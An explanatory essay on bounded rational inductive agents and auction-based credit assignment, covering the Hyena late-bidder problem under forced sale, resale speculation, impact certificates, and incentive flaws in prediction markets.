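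For coverage, suppose a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid infinitely often but wins only finitely often. After its last win it spends nothing, so its allowances accumulate until it owns more than 1. Its wealth then no longer limits its bids, so it wins the next time its promise exceeds the highest rival bid, which contradicts the assumption. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must therefore keep winning and losing money, or it would be rich enough to bid what it promises. Since its allowances add up to infinity, its losses must too, as coverage requires of its record.

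The auction also stops the rich trader who held down the estimate for 10, because a hypothesis can bid only on its own recommendation and cannot bet against another's. With the rewards rescaled to 0.5 and 1, a rich hypothesis that recommends 5 could still keep a rival from winning by promising 1, but it would pay 1 for a reward of 0.5 in every round and soon run out of money. The hypothesis that recommends 10 then wins, the agent takes the 10, and the observed reward matches the promise.

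### What the tests cost

Oesterheld told Filan that if one of a BRIA's hypotheses is disastrous, the agent will still take the disastrous action every once in a while. It never stops making such mistakes, but it learns to make them in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. A logical inductor can do better with beliefs, because it can give a new trader a tiny sum, so that the trader's bets hardly move the price. A BRIA can't limit a hypothesis's influence this way, because it has to choose one option outright.

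The designer can choose how fast to hand out money. Larger allowances bring a good hypothesis to its first test sooner, but they also fund more bad hypotheses, which keep interrupting the good one long after it has done well in tests. The theorems describe the limit of infinitely many rounds and don't give a general rate of learning, so they offer little help to an agent that has to choose well in its first hundred decisions.

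To run the auction, the agent runs its hypotheses, compares their bids and updates their accounts, which takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses alone. Some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent needed no more time than its hypotheses have, some hypothesis could compute the agent's next choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. It would forever promise more than the agent and never be tested, which violates the coverage requirement.

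### Why a lottery ends up at its expected reward

So far the options have paid fixed amounts. Suppose now that one option in each round is a lottery, whose draws are independent across rounds and whose expected reward some hypothesis can calculate quickly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of the lotteries' expected rewards. If each round offers several such lotteries, the agent learns to choose the one with the highest expected reward in nearly all rounds.

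Suppose drilling the deep well in the valley has an 80% chance of finding water. Water counts as a reward of 1 and a dry hole as 0, and a hypothesis recommends drilling there with a promise of 0.79. Each test adds 0.21 to the hypothesis's record if there is water and subtracts 0.79 if the hole is dry, for an average gain of 0.01. After 10,000 tests, the expected record is +100, and luck typically moves it by about 40 in either direction. After a million tests, it is +10,000, give or take 400. By the law of large numbers, the record can't keep falling, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often.

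The agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.79 from some round on. The same argument works for promises of 0.799, 0.7999 and so on, so the estimate rises to 0.8 in the limit. The agent must not overestimate on average, so its rewards have to reach 0.8 too. The hypothesis promises slightly less than 0.8 because promising exactly 0.8 would make its average gain zero, and bad luck alone could then lower its record a lot. A hypothesis that promised 0.9 for the same well would lose 0.1 per test on average and run out of money.

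A similar theorem covers rewards that only look random. Suppose one option pays a binary digit of π, 0 or 1, from far along its expansion, and the other pays a known amount *x*. The digits are fixed, but as far as anyone knows, no fast program predicts them better than a coin flip. If that is right, a BRIA learns to choose the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the known amount when *x* is above 0.5. The theorem requires that no program within the agent's computing limits can pick out rounds whose digits average more or less than 0.5. Otherwise the agent could happen to test a hypothesis only in rounds where it does badly, and reject it unfairly.

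### What happens when two such agents meet

In a game, an agent's reward depends on what another agent does, and that other agent may be predicting the first. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, for example, both players might get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. The *folk theorem* of Oesterheld and colleagues says that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, a BRIA with at least the simplest hypotheses never averages less than its guarantee in the limit. Two BRIAs can therefore keep cooperating even though each cares only about the present round, whereas learners that minimise regret necessarily end up defecting.

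The proof depends on when the tests take place. Suppose both agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate a reward of 0.5. If a hypothesis recommends defection and promises 1, they have to test it because the promise exceeds their estimate. In the proof, each agent's test takes place in a round when the other player also defects. The hypothesis then earns 0.2, which is 0.8 less than it promised. Its record drops by that amount, and the agent has good grounds to reject it.

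The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that independent agents will find it, because the two agents in the proof share a schedule designed for this purpose. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because a hypothesis that wins one auction and defects also wins the other, and both copies earn the low reward. But if hypotheses can act on something that differs between the two auctions, such as a pixel on a wall, they can defect while the other side cooperates. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents mostly learned to defect.

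### One decision at a time

All these results are about decisions that are rewarded immediately. If taking a blue box brings a high reward today and low rewards for the next thousand rounds, a BRIA still learns to take it. Unless someone extended the method to plans with several steps, a village that waits weeks for its water could use the auction only by treating the whole job, from survey to pump, as a single option.

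The immediate reward also matters to the argument about lotteries. The driller's hypothesis could afford to promise 0.79 because it collected every reward of 1 along with every 0. It paid its bid before the drilling and received the result before anyone could bid again. No hypothesis in this auction holds a reward contract while news about its value arrives, so a rival can't take the good draws and leave it with the bad ones.

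## How can a bidder who waits for a coin flip make a good action worth less?

In *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asks what would happen if an auction like the one inside a BRIA had to choose plans whose rewards arrive days later. The comment came out of his discussions with Sam Eisenstat. Its argument rests on one numerical example, with no theorem or simulation, and nobody appears to have published a formal treatment since.

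Gietelink Oldenziel imagines a series of decisions and rewards, in which a reward can depend on any earlier decision. If the auction sells one action at a time, an outsider can wreck a plan by bidding slightly more for one essential step. For example, a bidder who has paid for a pilot hole in the valley might lose the next auction to someone who moves the drill to the hill. He compares this problem to ADHD and proposes letting a bidder, or a group of bidders, buy a whole sequence of actions for a lump sum. Because the reward may come much later, bidders can also buy a reward contract, which entitles them to a particular day's reward on condition that the decision maker takes certain actions.

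The auction then needs a rule for offers that arrive while the plan is under way. If owners may refuse them, a rich owner can shut out everyone else for a long time. The alternative is *forced sale*, under which the owner must sell to anyone who bids more than the owner paid. The Hyena problem arises under forced sale.

### The example

On Day 1, the decision maker chooses an action. The best one available, action *a*, leads to the flip of a fair coin on Day 2. The reward arrives on Day 3 and is 15 for heads and 5 for tails. The expected reward is 10, more than any other action offers, so a sensible bidder should be willing to pay up to 10 for the reward contract.

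Suppose someone pays 10 for the contract. A *late bidder*, whom Gietelink Oldenziel calls the Hyena bidder because it tries to steal the prey, waits for the coin flip. On heads, it bids just over 10, and the owner must hand over a contract now worth 15. On tails, it bids nothing, and the owner keeps a contract worth 5. If we ignore the small excess over 10, the results are as follows.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
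|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays on Day 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Owner receives | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Owner's profit | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Late bidder's profit | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The late bidder's profit equals the owner's loss, and action *a* still produces 10 on average, so the late bidder doesn't harm the decision maker as long as someone keeps paying 10 for the contract. But an owner who loses 2.5 per purchase will use up 100 in about 40 purchases, unless it learns to bid less first. Either way, the late bidder "screws up the credit allocation", as Gietelink Oldenziel puts it: the price of the contract falls, and the auction may then choose a worse action.

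### How far the price falls

The comment notes that the contract is now worth less to the sensible bidder. It gives no formula for the new price, but we can derive one from the example. An owner who paid 10 gets back 7.5 on average, but bidding 7.5 would still lose money, because a lower bid also lowers the price at which the late bidder can take the contract. An owner who pays 7.5 has to sell for just over 7.5 on heads and receives 5 on tails, for an average of about 6.25.

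Let *X* be the reward and *p* the price that the owner paid. The late bidder buys whenever *X* is above *p*, so the owner receives *p* in those cases and *X* in all others. That is the smaller of the two numbers, and the owner's expected revenue is

E[min(*X*, *p*)],

where E stands for the expected value. Its expected loss is the price minus this revenue, or

*p* − E[min(*X*, *p*)] = E[max(*p* − *X*, 0)].

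The loss is zero only if *X* can never fall below *p*, so the break-even bid is the worst possible outcome, which is 5 in the example. At that price the owner receives 5 whichever way the coin lands. Half the time, the late bidder pays 5 for a contract worth 15, so its average profit is 5.

Now add a safe action that always pays 7. Its contract never rises above 7, so no late bidder can profit from it, and bidders will pay up to 7 for it but no more than 5 for action *a*. The auction chooses the safe action, and the decision maker gives up 3 in expected reward. More generally, if bidders offer their break-even bids, the auction picks the action with the best worst outcome, even though no bidder dislikes risk. Decision theorists call this extremely cautious rule *maximin*.

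The distortion is even worse for the village's wells. A contract on a deep well should be worth 80 in the valley and 30 on the hill. Suppose the drill brings up wet or dry sand a day before the village pays, so everyone at the site knows the result. A dry hole pays 0 at either site, and both contracts have a break-even bid of 0. A surveyor who sells these contracts then gets nothing for either site, so the price no longer gives her a reason to prefer the valley.

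The break-even bid doesn't depend on how likely the bad outcome is. If action *a* paid 15 in 99 cases out of 100 and 5 in the other, its expected reward would be 14.9, and the break-even bid would still be 5. But when the bad outcome is rarer, an owner who ignores the problem loses less on average. One who paid 14 for that contract would lose 9 in one case out of 100, or an average of 0.09 per purchase. If bidders learn only from their own profits and losses, they could need hundreds of purchases to notice, and the price could stay close to the expected reward in the meantime. With a fair coin, they would notice within a few purchases.

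More news before the payout doesn't help the owner. A late bidder who buys after a first coin flip becomes the new owner, and has to sell if a second flip goes well. It can profit only if the second flip cannot leave the reward below the price it paid. The profit tends to go to whoever can still bid after the last news arrives.

### An option that nobody paid for

In finance, a *call option* is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Its holder uses it when the thing turns out to be worth more than that price and otherwise lets it lapse. This is the late bidder's position. Its profit is max(*X* − *p*, 0), which is the payoff of a call option on the reward with a fixed price of *p*. The owner holds the reward but has given that option away:

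min(*X*, *p*) = *X* − max(*X* − *p*, 0).

When the owner has paid 10, the option to buy at 10 is worth 2.5. An ordinary option costs money, but forced sale lets the late bidder have this one for free. If the late bidder had to pay 2.5 for it on Day 1, the owner would break even. Each time the owner lowers its bid by 1, it saves 1 but also lowers the fixed price, which makes the option worth another 0.5. The owner therefore has to lower its bid by 5 to eliminate a loss of 2.5.

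Dealers in financial markets face a similar problem, because they post prices at which anyone may trade, including people who know more than they do. In *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, Copeland and Galai say that a dealer who posts such prices gives better-informed traders two options, one to buy from the dealer and one to sell to the dealer. Dealers protect themselves by selling at a higher price than they buy. The gap between the two prices grows with the variability of returns, as expected if the gap pays for options. In a later model by Glosten and Milgrom, summarised in *Asymmetric Information and Bid-Ask Spreads in the Eurocurrency Markets*, dealers generally need such a gap just to break even.

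The owner of a reward contract is worse off than these dealers in two ways. First, forced sale makes the contract's selling price equal to its buying price, so the owner has no gap between them. Second, dealers also earn money from customers who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. The owner in the example has no such customers, because the only person who ever wants the contract has seen the coin come up heads.

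### If the late bidder has to pay more

So far the late bidder has paid almost nothing beyond *p*. Competition from others could force it to pay more. Let its price on heads be *p* plus a share *k* of the remaining gap to 15, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. The owner then breaks even when

*p* = ½ × [*p* + *k*(15 − *p*)] + ½ × 5.

Solving for *p* gives

break-even bid = (15*k* + 5) / (1 + *k*).

This is a weighted average of 15 and 5, where heads has weight *k* and tails has weight 1. An owner who gets only a quarter of the gap should bid as if the odds of heads were a quarter of what they really are.

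| Share *k* | Price on heads | Break-even bid | Late bidder's average profit | Choice against a safe 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Safe action |
| 1/4 | 9 | 7 | 3 | Tie |
| 1/2 | 11.67 | 8.33 | 1.67 | Action *a* |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 0 | Action *a* |

Action *a* wins only if *k* is above 1/4, so in this example the late bidder can keep almost three quarters of the gap without changing the decision. That money would otherwise reward whoever made action *a* possible. If the safe action were worth 9, *a* would win only if *k* were above 2/3.

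The share depends mainly on how many people see the coin in time to bid. The closest formal model is in *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (Moallemi, Pai and Robinson, 2025), which studies auctions of assets whose market price moves while bidding is open, so that later bidders know more about what the asset is worth. If several bidders can wait for the news, each bids the full value. In the coin example, two informed late bidders who compete on heads will push the price up to 15, which makes *k* equal to 1 and removes the problem. A lone bidder offers the lowest price the seller will accept whenever that is profitable, and its profit is the value of a call option, as in the Hyena example.

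The effect depends on how many bidders can react to a particular piece of news, which may be far fewer than the number in the market. *Last look* is the advantage of a bidder who sees a rival's bid and can still respond when the others no longer can. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) describes it in auctions among firms that assemble blocks of blockchain transactions, where a slightly faster connection can be enough to gain it. Speed helps only if some information about the bids comes out before the deadline. Forced sale guarantees this if the late bidder knows what the owner paid, because that is the price it has to beat.

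### What else the problem depends on

The late bidder can act only if the result of the coin flip arrives before the payout and while bidding is still open. If the sale on Day 1 is final, or if nobody sees the result until Day 3, the contract is worth 10 again. This is why the problem doesn't arise in the one-step auction of Oesterheld and colleagues.

A forecast of the coin also lowers the break-even bid, but by less than seeing the coin itself. Suppose that on Day 2 bidders see only a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The contract is worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 after a forecast of heads and 7 after a forecast of tails. The late bidder buys only after a forecast of heads, so at worst the owner is left with a contract worth 7. The break-even bid is therefore 7, so action *a* ties with the safe action, and it would lose if the forecast were more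 reliable.

The problem also requires the sale price to depend on the old bid. In bucket-brigade markets, such as those of *Economy of Minds* and of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, the price is the new bid, regardless of what the previous owner paid. A good coin flip can therefore raise the price, though how much still depends on who is bidding.

Moallemi and colleagues calculate what happens in a first-price auction when one bidder, Bob, knows the value and another, Alice, has to bid before it becomes known. Bob doesn't see Alice's bid. She can't simply offer the expected value, because Bob would outbid her when the asset was worth more and let her win when it was worth less. She also can't make any other predictable bid above the minimum, so she randomises, and in equilibrium she earns nothing on average. Without a minimum price, Bob's expected profit is

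E[max(*v*₁ − *v*₂, 0)],

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two independent draws of the asset's value.

Their model assumes a continuous range of values, but the same reasoning works for the coin. Two independent flips give heads and then tails one time in four, and the difference in value is then 10, so Bob's average profit is 2.5. The seller receives the remaining 7.5. In the bidding that produces these averages, Alice offers 5 half the time and between 5 and 10 otherwise, while Bob offers 5 after tails and between 5 and 10 after heads.

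An owner who had to sell its contract in this kind of auction on Day 2 could therefore afford to pay up to 7.5 on Day 1, which is enough to beat the safe action even though only one late bidder has seen the coin. The owner does better here because Bob has to bid without seeing Alice's bid, whereas a late bidder under forced sale knows exactly how much it needs to pay. Moallemi and colleagues note that if Bob could see Alice's bid before making his own, the auction would break down, since he would outbid her only when that was profitable.

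They also show that the late bidder's profit grows with the amount of news he can wait for. Under their standard model of market prices, Bob gains about 5.6% of the value when news typically moves it by 10%, and about 28% when news typically moves it by 50%. The seller loses the same amounts. Bob therefore has a reason to spend money on waiting longer or reacting faster, which increases his share of the reward but not the reward itself.

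Forced sale would also be harmless if the owner could change its price. An owner who sees heads could ask for 15, and the late bidder would gain nothing. The Hayek machine gives its owner a similar protection. In the coin example, the owner could protect itself without even seeing the coin, by announcing on Day 1 that it will not sell for less than 15. It would then receive 15 or 5, as if the late bidder did not exist. But an owner who can set such a price can turn away almost any offer, which is close to having a right to refuse.

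Whether the lower price leads to a wrong choice depends on the alternatives. If the best other action is worth 4, the auction still chooses action *a*, even at a price of 5. If the other action is worth 7, the auction chooses it instead and loses 3 in value. The loss approaches 5 when the alternative is worth only slightly more than 5. A decision maker whose good actions are much better than the rest would rarely make this mistake. It would still assign credit badly, because an agent that set up action *a* and sold the contract for 5 would receive only half of the value it created.

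### Why doesn't the late bidder buy earlier?

The example assumes that the late bidder won't buy the contract on Day 1, but waiting earns it money only if somebody else does. Once sensible bidders offer no more than 5, the auction chooses the safe action and nobody flips a coin, so the late bidder earns nothing. It would do better to buy the contract itself. If it pays just over 7 on Day 1 and no other bidder can see the coin in time, nobody will take the contract away on heads. It then collects an average of 10, for a profit of almost 3, and the decision maker gets its best action.

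A single late bidder with enough money and foresight therefore corrects the distortion it created. The distortion lasts only if something prevents this, such as the bidder having too little money on Day 1 or being a simple program that reacts to coins and doesn't plan. The second possibility is realistic in markets like the Hayek machine, whose agents start as random code.

Rivalry between late bidders can also lower the break-even bid. Suppose there are *n* potential late bidders, and chance decides which one sees the coin in time. If one of them buys the contract on Day 1, it has a 1/*n* chance of being the one that sees the coin, and only then is it safe from rivals. Otherwise a rival takes the contract on heads for just over *p*. On average the owner keeps a share 1/*n* of the gap, which is the formula for *k* again. The break-even bid is 8.33 with two such bidders and 7 with four. With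 more than four, action *a* loses to the safe action. Adding bidders makes the problem worse here, but solves it when they all see the coin at once.

Even with two bidders, it's possible that neither will buy. A bidder who buys at 7 can expect a profit of 1. If its rival buys at 7 instead, the bidder can expect a profit of 2, because half the time it sees the coin and then gains 8 on heads. Each therefore prefers that the other buy, and if both wait, the auction chooses the safe action and both earn nothing.

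### Speculators in auctions with resale

Economists have studied bidders who buy only to profit from a resale, though mostly in markets where owners sell voluntarily. In *Speculation in Standard Auctions with Resale*, Garratt and Tröger (2006) add a speculator to an auction. Everybody knows that the speculator has no use for the item. Its only reason to bid is the chance to win the item and resell it to a bidder who wants it.

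In their simplest case, there is one such user, whose value for the item is private. Suppose that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that nothing is lost by waiting. In a first-price auction, the user bids a quarter of her value. If the speculator wins with a bid of 0.2, it knows that her value is below 0.8. Its best offer is to sell at 0.4, which she accepts half the time, so it gets back 0.2 on average and makes no profit. Garratt and Tröger prove that the speculator never profits in a first-price auction. It can still do harm, since a user whose value is 0.3 may end up without the item.

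A second-price auction also has an equilibrium in which everyone bids their true value and the speculator stays out, but it has many others in which the speculator profits. For example, users with values below 0.8 may bid 0 and wait for the speculator's offer, while those with higher values bid their true value. The speculator then wins 80% of the time and pays the second-highest bid, which is 0. It again asks 0.4 and sells half the time, so its average profit over all auctions is 0.16.

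Unlike the late bidder, this speculator buys before the others do, learns nothing from chance, and sells only to someone who accepts its price. When several users take part, Garratt and Tröger find that resale never reduces the original seller's revenue in a first-price auction and may raise or lower it in a second-price auction. In the coin example, however, forced sale lowers the amount the original seller can get from 10 to 5. The possibility of resale therefore can't fully explain the loss, and the price at which the owner has to sell matters more.

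New information matters more in the model in Haile's (2003) *Auctions with private uncertainty and resale opportunities*, where the winner of a first auction can hold a second one. Garratt and Tröger point out that bidders in this model learn exactly what the item is worth to them only after the first auction. Haile finds that the prospect of resale can make the item worth more or less to a bidder than it would be otherwise.

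A coin flip could make an item worth more if its owner can resell it. Suppose two bidders each flip their own coin after the first auction, and the item is worth 15 to a bidder who gets heads and 5 to one who gets tails. The item is worth 10 on average to an owner who can't resell it. If the other bidder pays the full 15, an owner who can resell at any time gains another 10 when it gets tails and the other bidder gets heads. This happens a quarter of the time, which raises the item's average value to 12.5. But a bidder who expects to buy the item cheaply in the second auction has less reason to win the first, so it may bid less there.

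When resale is voluntary, the owner can sell if selling is better and keep the item if it isn't. A forced sale gives that choice to the late bidder instead, and the owner's expected return falls below 10. In both *Auctions with private uncertainty* and the Hyena example, later trading changes the value of what bidders buy today, but the paper doesn't imply that the value must fall.

Some field evidence also suggests that bidders take resale into account. *Auctions with Resale When Private Values Are Uncertain* examines nearly 3,000 auctions of the right to cut timber in British Columbia between 1996 and 2000. It compares bidders who were likely to have opportunities to resell with those who weren't, and finds differences that fit its theory. However, these loggers could choose whether to sell, so their bids are not direct evidence about forced sale.

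Eschenbaum and Greber (2025), in *Repeated Auctions with Speculators*, study a closer parallel: Nouns DAO, a blockchain group that auctions one membership share a day and lets departing members take some of the common treasury under certain conditions. Some buyers join only to leave with the money, and in September 2023 a large group of departing members took about $27 million. One remedy Eschenbaum and Greber analyse is to cap the value of a share at the price its owner paid. In their model, this always keeps speculators out, because they can never get back more than they paid.

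An owner under forced sale faces the same cap, since it receives the reward or the price it paid, whichever is smaller. The cap is useful in Nouns DAO because ordinary members value their shares for reasons other than the payout. But the sensible bidder for action *a* wants only the payout, and it needs the 15 on heads to make up for the 5 on tails.

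## In what other ways can traders profit from chance?

The late bidder profits because it can wait to bid until the coin has landed. A bidder who must commit beforehand can still profit from chance if somebody else covers its losses, or if it can influence how the coin lands.

### Debts that vanish

Suppose an auction lets bidders pay after the reward arrives and cancels whatever a bankrupt bidder still owes. An agent with a wealth of 2 bids 8 for a gamble that pays 12 or 0 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 6 on average, so an agent that had to pay its debts in full would expect to lose 2. But this agent can lose only the 2 it has. If the gamble pays 12, the agent ends up with 2 + 12 − 8 = 6. If the gamble pays 0, the agent ends up with 0 instead of −6. Its expected wealth is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, up from 2.

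A solvent bidder would offer at most 7 for a safe action worth 7, so the gamble wins the auction and the decision maker earns 6 on average instead of 7. The seller also receives less than the price on average, since it collects 8 half the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 5.

An agent that owns *w* and bids a larger sum *b* ends up with an average of ½ × (*w* + 12 − *b*). That is more than *w* whenever *b* is below 12 − *w*, so a poorer agent can bid more and still profit on average.

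| Agent's wealth | Break-even bid if debts vanish | Highest sensible bid if it must pay in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 6 |

Any agent with less than 5 to lose can outbid the safe action, and an agent with nothing to lose can bid up to the value of the best possible outcome. This is the reverse of the Hyena example, where the break-even bid fell to the value of the worst possible outcome. There, the late bidder's free option to buy made the auction select safe actions too often, but when insolvent bidders can walk away from their debts, it selects risky actions too often.

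Making agents pay their bids in advance from wealth they already have removes that option. The agent with 2 can then bid at most 2. An agent that owns 8 and bids all of it ends up with 12 or 0, an average of 6, so it bears the expected loss of 2 itself. The Hayek machine and the BRIA auction both limit bids to the bidder's wealth.

Borrowing doesn't bring the problem back if lenders understand the gamble. If the agent with 2 borrows 6 to bid 8, the lender is repaid only when the gamble succeeds, so it has to demand 12 in that case to break even. The agent ends up with nothing whether or not the gamble succeeds. But a careless lender would bear the loss that the seller bore before.

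The rule has a drawback, since an agent that owns 2 and has found an action worth 9 can't outbid the safe action either. The rule also works only if the reward can't fall below zero. When an action can do damage, the bidder may pay its whole bid in advance and still leave most of the loss to others.

### Certificates for projects that turned out well

That situation arises in markets for *impact certificates*, which are shares in the credit for a charitable project. In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander (2022) gives the example of a plan that would rid Senegal of malaria for $1 million and bring benefits worth $5 million. Investors put up the $1 million and receive the certificates. If the plan works, a charitable foundation buys the certificates for $5 million. The foundation only has to recognise success afterwards, while investors have to forecast it at their own risk.

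Now suppose the treatment has a 25% chance of causing cancer across the country, at a cost of $100 million. If the benefit arrives only when nothing goes wrong, the project's average value is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 100 = −21.25 million dollars, before subtracting its $1 million cost. An investor still expects to receive 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 million dollars for the $1 million, because the certificates are worthless after a disaster but nobody can make their owners pay for the damage.

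The size of the harm doesn't affect the investor's expected profit. With these numbers, the project does more good than harm on average only if the chance of disaster is below about 4%, but investors can expect a profit even when that chance is as high as 80%. Between those figures, investors fund a project that makes the world worse on average.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by the forum user Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the general argument. Certificates in an extremely harmful project are worth nothing, the same as certificates in a useless one. A project's certificates can therefore sell for a high price even if every trader knows that the project is harmful on average. The post's main concern is work on threats to human survival, where a well-meant project can easily backfire, for example by publicising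 a dangerous virology experiment.

Short selling, a bet that a price will fall, doesn't help. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt discuss a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will be worth $1 million. The certificates' correct price today is $100,000, so anyone who bets on a lower value loses money on average. The traders have accurately forecast the payments, which don't account for the harm.

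A late bidder profits at the expense of the contract's owner, who can respond by bidding less. But the victims of a failed malaria treatment aren't in the market, so their losses don't lower any bid.

### Proposed safeguards

One proposal asks foundations to pay no more than a project was worth in expectation before it began. The malaria project would earn nothing even if it succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt this is enough. A certificate's price depends on the most any future buyer will pay, so careful foundations can't offset a careless one. Even a careful foundation may overrate a gamble once it knows the gamble succeeded. Alexander notes that the rule also gives up some of the market's benefit, because foundations must again work out what might have happened. He thinks spotting possible bad effects may still be easier than predicting success.

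A commenter on the forum post suggests requiring participants to deposit collateral at the start, which they would lose if the project did harm. In the malaria example, the investors' expected profit is $2.75 million, so the collateral has to exceed $2.75 million / 0.25 = $11 million to deter them, which is a lot to lock up for a project costing $1 million. The commenter acknowledges that too large a deposit would also discourage risky projects that are good on average. Another participant in the discussion objects that traders could move to an exchange that doesn't require collateral, though the foundations that buy the certificates might refuse to follow them there.

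Insurance requires less cash from the people who run the project. An insurer would pay for any harm, as measured afterwards by a trusted board, and would charge for the risk in advance. A fair premium for the malaria project would be 0.25 × 100 = 25 million dollars, far more than the project could earn. This works only if the founders must buy the policy before they begin. A reply in the discussion gives the example of Bob, whose project is equally likely to save one person or kill two. If Bob has to insure himself only when he sells his certificate, he can wait for the outcome and will need a policy only if nobody has died. The insurer must also be rich enough to pay, or its bankruptcy caps the loss again.

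The team running an early impact market replied on the forum that it could hide or delete any certificate and shut down the whole site. It also pointed out that prize contests already reward lucky gambles without routinely causing catastrophes. Other replies compared the problem with limited liability, the rule that shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Businesses take risks under that rule all the time, and its defenders argue that people would start too few businesses without it.

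The comparison with businesses is partly right, but the discussion raises two objections to it. A harmful business tends to stop growing, and its victims can sue, whereas a single leak of dangerous information can't be undone. Projects funded only by an impact market are also suspect as a group, because every ordinary charitable funder has passed them over. However, some of them will be good projects that nobody noticed, and the market is meant to find those.

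In *what happened to impact markets*, the funding platform Manifund reports that its small-scale tests "didn't pan out", mainly because they weren't worth the complication. Manifund still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale, but suggests that many founders could set up ordinary companies and sell shares instead. That would simplify the accounting, but shareholders in such companies also have limited liability, so large harms would still fall on other people.

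### Making the unlikely happen

In a prediction market, traders may also be able to profit by changing the odds of the event they bet on. Suppose a share that pays 1 if the village pump breaks this year costs 0.01. A trader who plans to break the pump makes 0.99 on each 0.01 invested, or 99 times the stake. Someone who can guard the pump would buy the opposite share for 0.99 and make 0.01, a return of about 1%. Buying pushes up the price, so the saboteur can't buy unlimited shares at 0.01, but sabotage remains far more profitable than protection. This is worrying because destroying something is usually easier than building it. It is known as the *entropy-market problem* in discussions of government by prediction market.

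The late bidder waits for news about an event without influencing it. The saboteur can buy before there is any news, and breaks the pump as well as distorting the price.

One response is to give both sides equal incentives, which could mean three things:

1. Raising the probability of an event slightly earns the same return as lowering it slightly.
2. Making the event happen earns the same return as preventing it.
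3. Multiplying the odds by some number earns the same return as dividing them by it.

A refundable deposit achieves the first. If the price *p* is below one half, the buyer of a share in the event adds a deposit of 1 − 2*p* and gets it back whatever happens. At a price of 0.01, the deposit is 0.98, so a share for or against the event ties up 0.99. A trader who moves the probability by a tenth of a percentage point in either direction then earns about 0.1%. The saboteur's return falls from 9,900% to 100%, though the guard's remains about 1%.

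For the second, the market also extends credit to buyers of the likelier side. A buyer who bets against the breakdown now pays 0.01 instead of 0.99, but owes another 0.98 if the pump breaks. The saboteur pays 0.99 and gains 0.99, while the guard pays 0.01 and gains 0.01, so each doubles their investment. This holds at every price.

| Rule, at a price of 0.01 | Saboteur pays | Saboteur's return | Guard pays | Guard's return |
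|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 0.01 | 9,900% | 0.99 | 1% |
| Deposit | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 1% |
| Deposit and credit | 0.99 | 100% | 0.01 | 100% |

Neither rule achieves the third kind of equality. Starting from 1%, doubling the odds raises the probability by 0.98 percentage points, while halving them lowers it by 0.50. For equal returns, the trader who doubles the odds must tie up 1.97 times as much money as the trader who halves them. For a tenfold change in the odds, the ratio must be 9.1. A deposit that depends only on the price can therefore equalise the returns for one size of change, but not for all sizes at once.

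Both rules have drawbacks. A lender can cancel the deposit's effect by advancing the money, at little risk because the trader is sure to get it back. The deposit also penalises honest forecasters. Someone who correctly believes that the pump has a 2% chance of breaking expects a 100% return on an ordinary share, but only 1% with the deposit.

The credit brings back the problem of unpaid debts. Suppose the pump really has a 10% chance of breaking. A solvent trader who bets against it at these prices gains 0.01 nine times in ten and loses 0.99 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.09. If the pump breaks, a trader who can default loses only the 0.01 it paid, so its expected profit is 0.008. Such traders would keep the price too low.

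### Two traders who decide the outcome

Even when returns are equal, people can still bet on what they control. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analyses markets where the traders jointly decide the result. In one of its examples, software engineers bet on a release date they can delay.

In the model, Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1. Each will later cast a vote of 0 or 1, and a market predicts the average of the two votes, starting at a price of ½. Alice trades first, and then Bob may trade. With some probability known to both, he stays out of the market and votes honestly, in line with his signal. Traders care only about trading profit.

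The traders deal with an automatic market maker, which pays them for improving the forecast. Under its logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price from *old* to *new* receives

*v* × ln(*new*/*old*) + (1 − *v*) × ln((1 − *new*)/(1 − *old*)),

where *v* is the average vote. A negative result is a loss.

If Alice lowers the price, she profits more from a low result, so she will certainly vote 0. Bob can work this out from the price. His own vote therefore decides whether the result is 0 or ½, and he can move the price to exactly the right number before voting. Working through the formula shows how his choice depends on how far Alice has gone:

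| Alice's price | Bob's profit if he votes 0 | Bob's profit if he votes 1 | Bob's best vote | Alice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1 | −0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Either | 0.47 if he votes 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.34 |

If Alice tries to take too much profit, Bob votes against her and she loses. A price of 0.2 leaves him just enough profit to make voting with her worthwhile. In the equilibrium that Chakraborty and Das call collusive, she sets the price to 0.2 or 0.8 and they vote the same way without communicating. Together they take the most that the market maker can lose, and Alice gets about 68% of it. Her share is 75% under one other common payment rule and 78% under another. When Bob trades, the final price is perfectly accurate, but it predicts a result that he and Alice arranged, and his vote doesn't depend on his signal.

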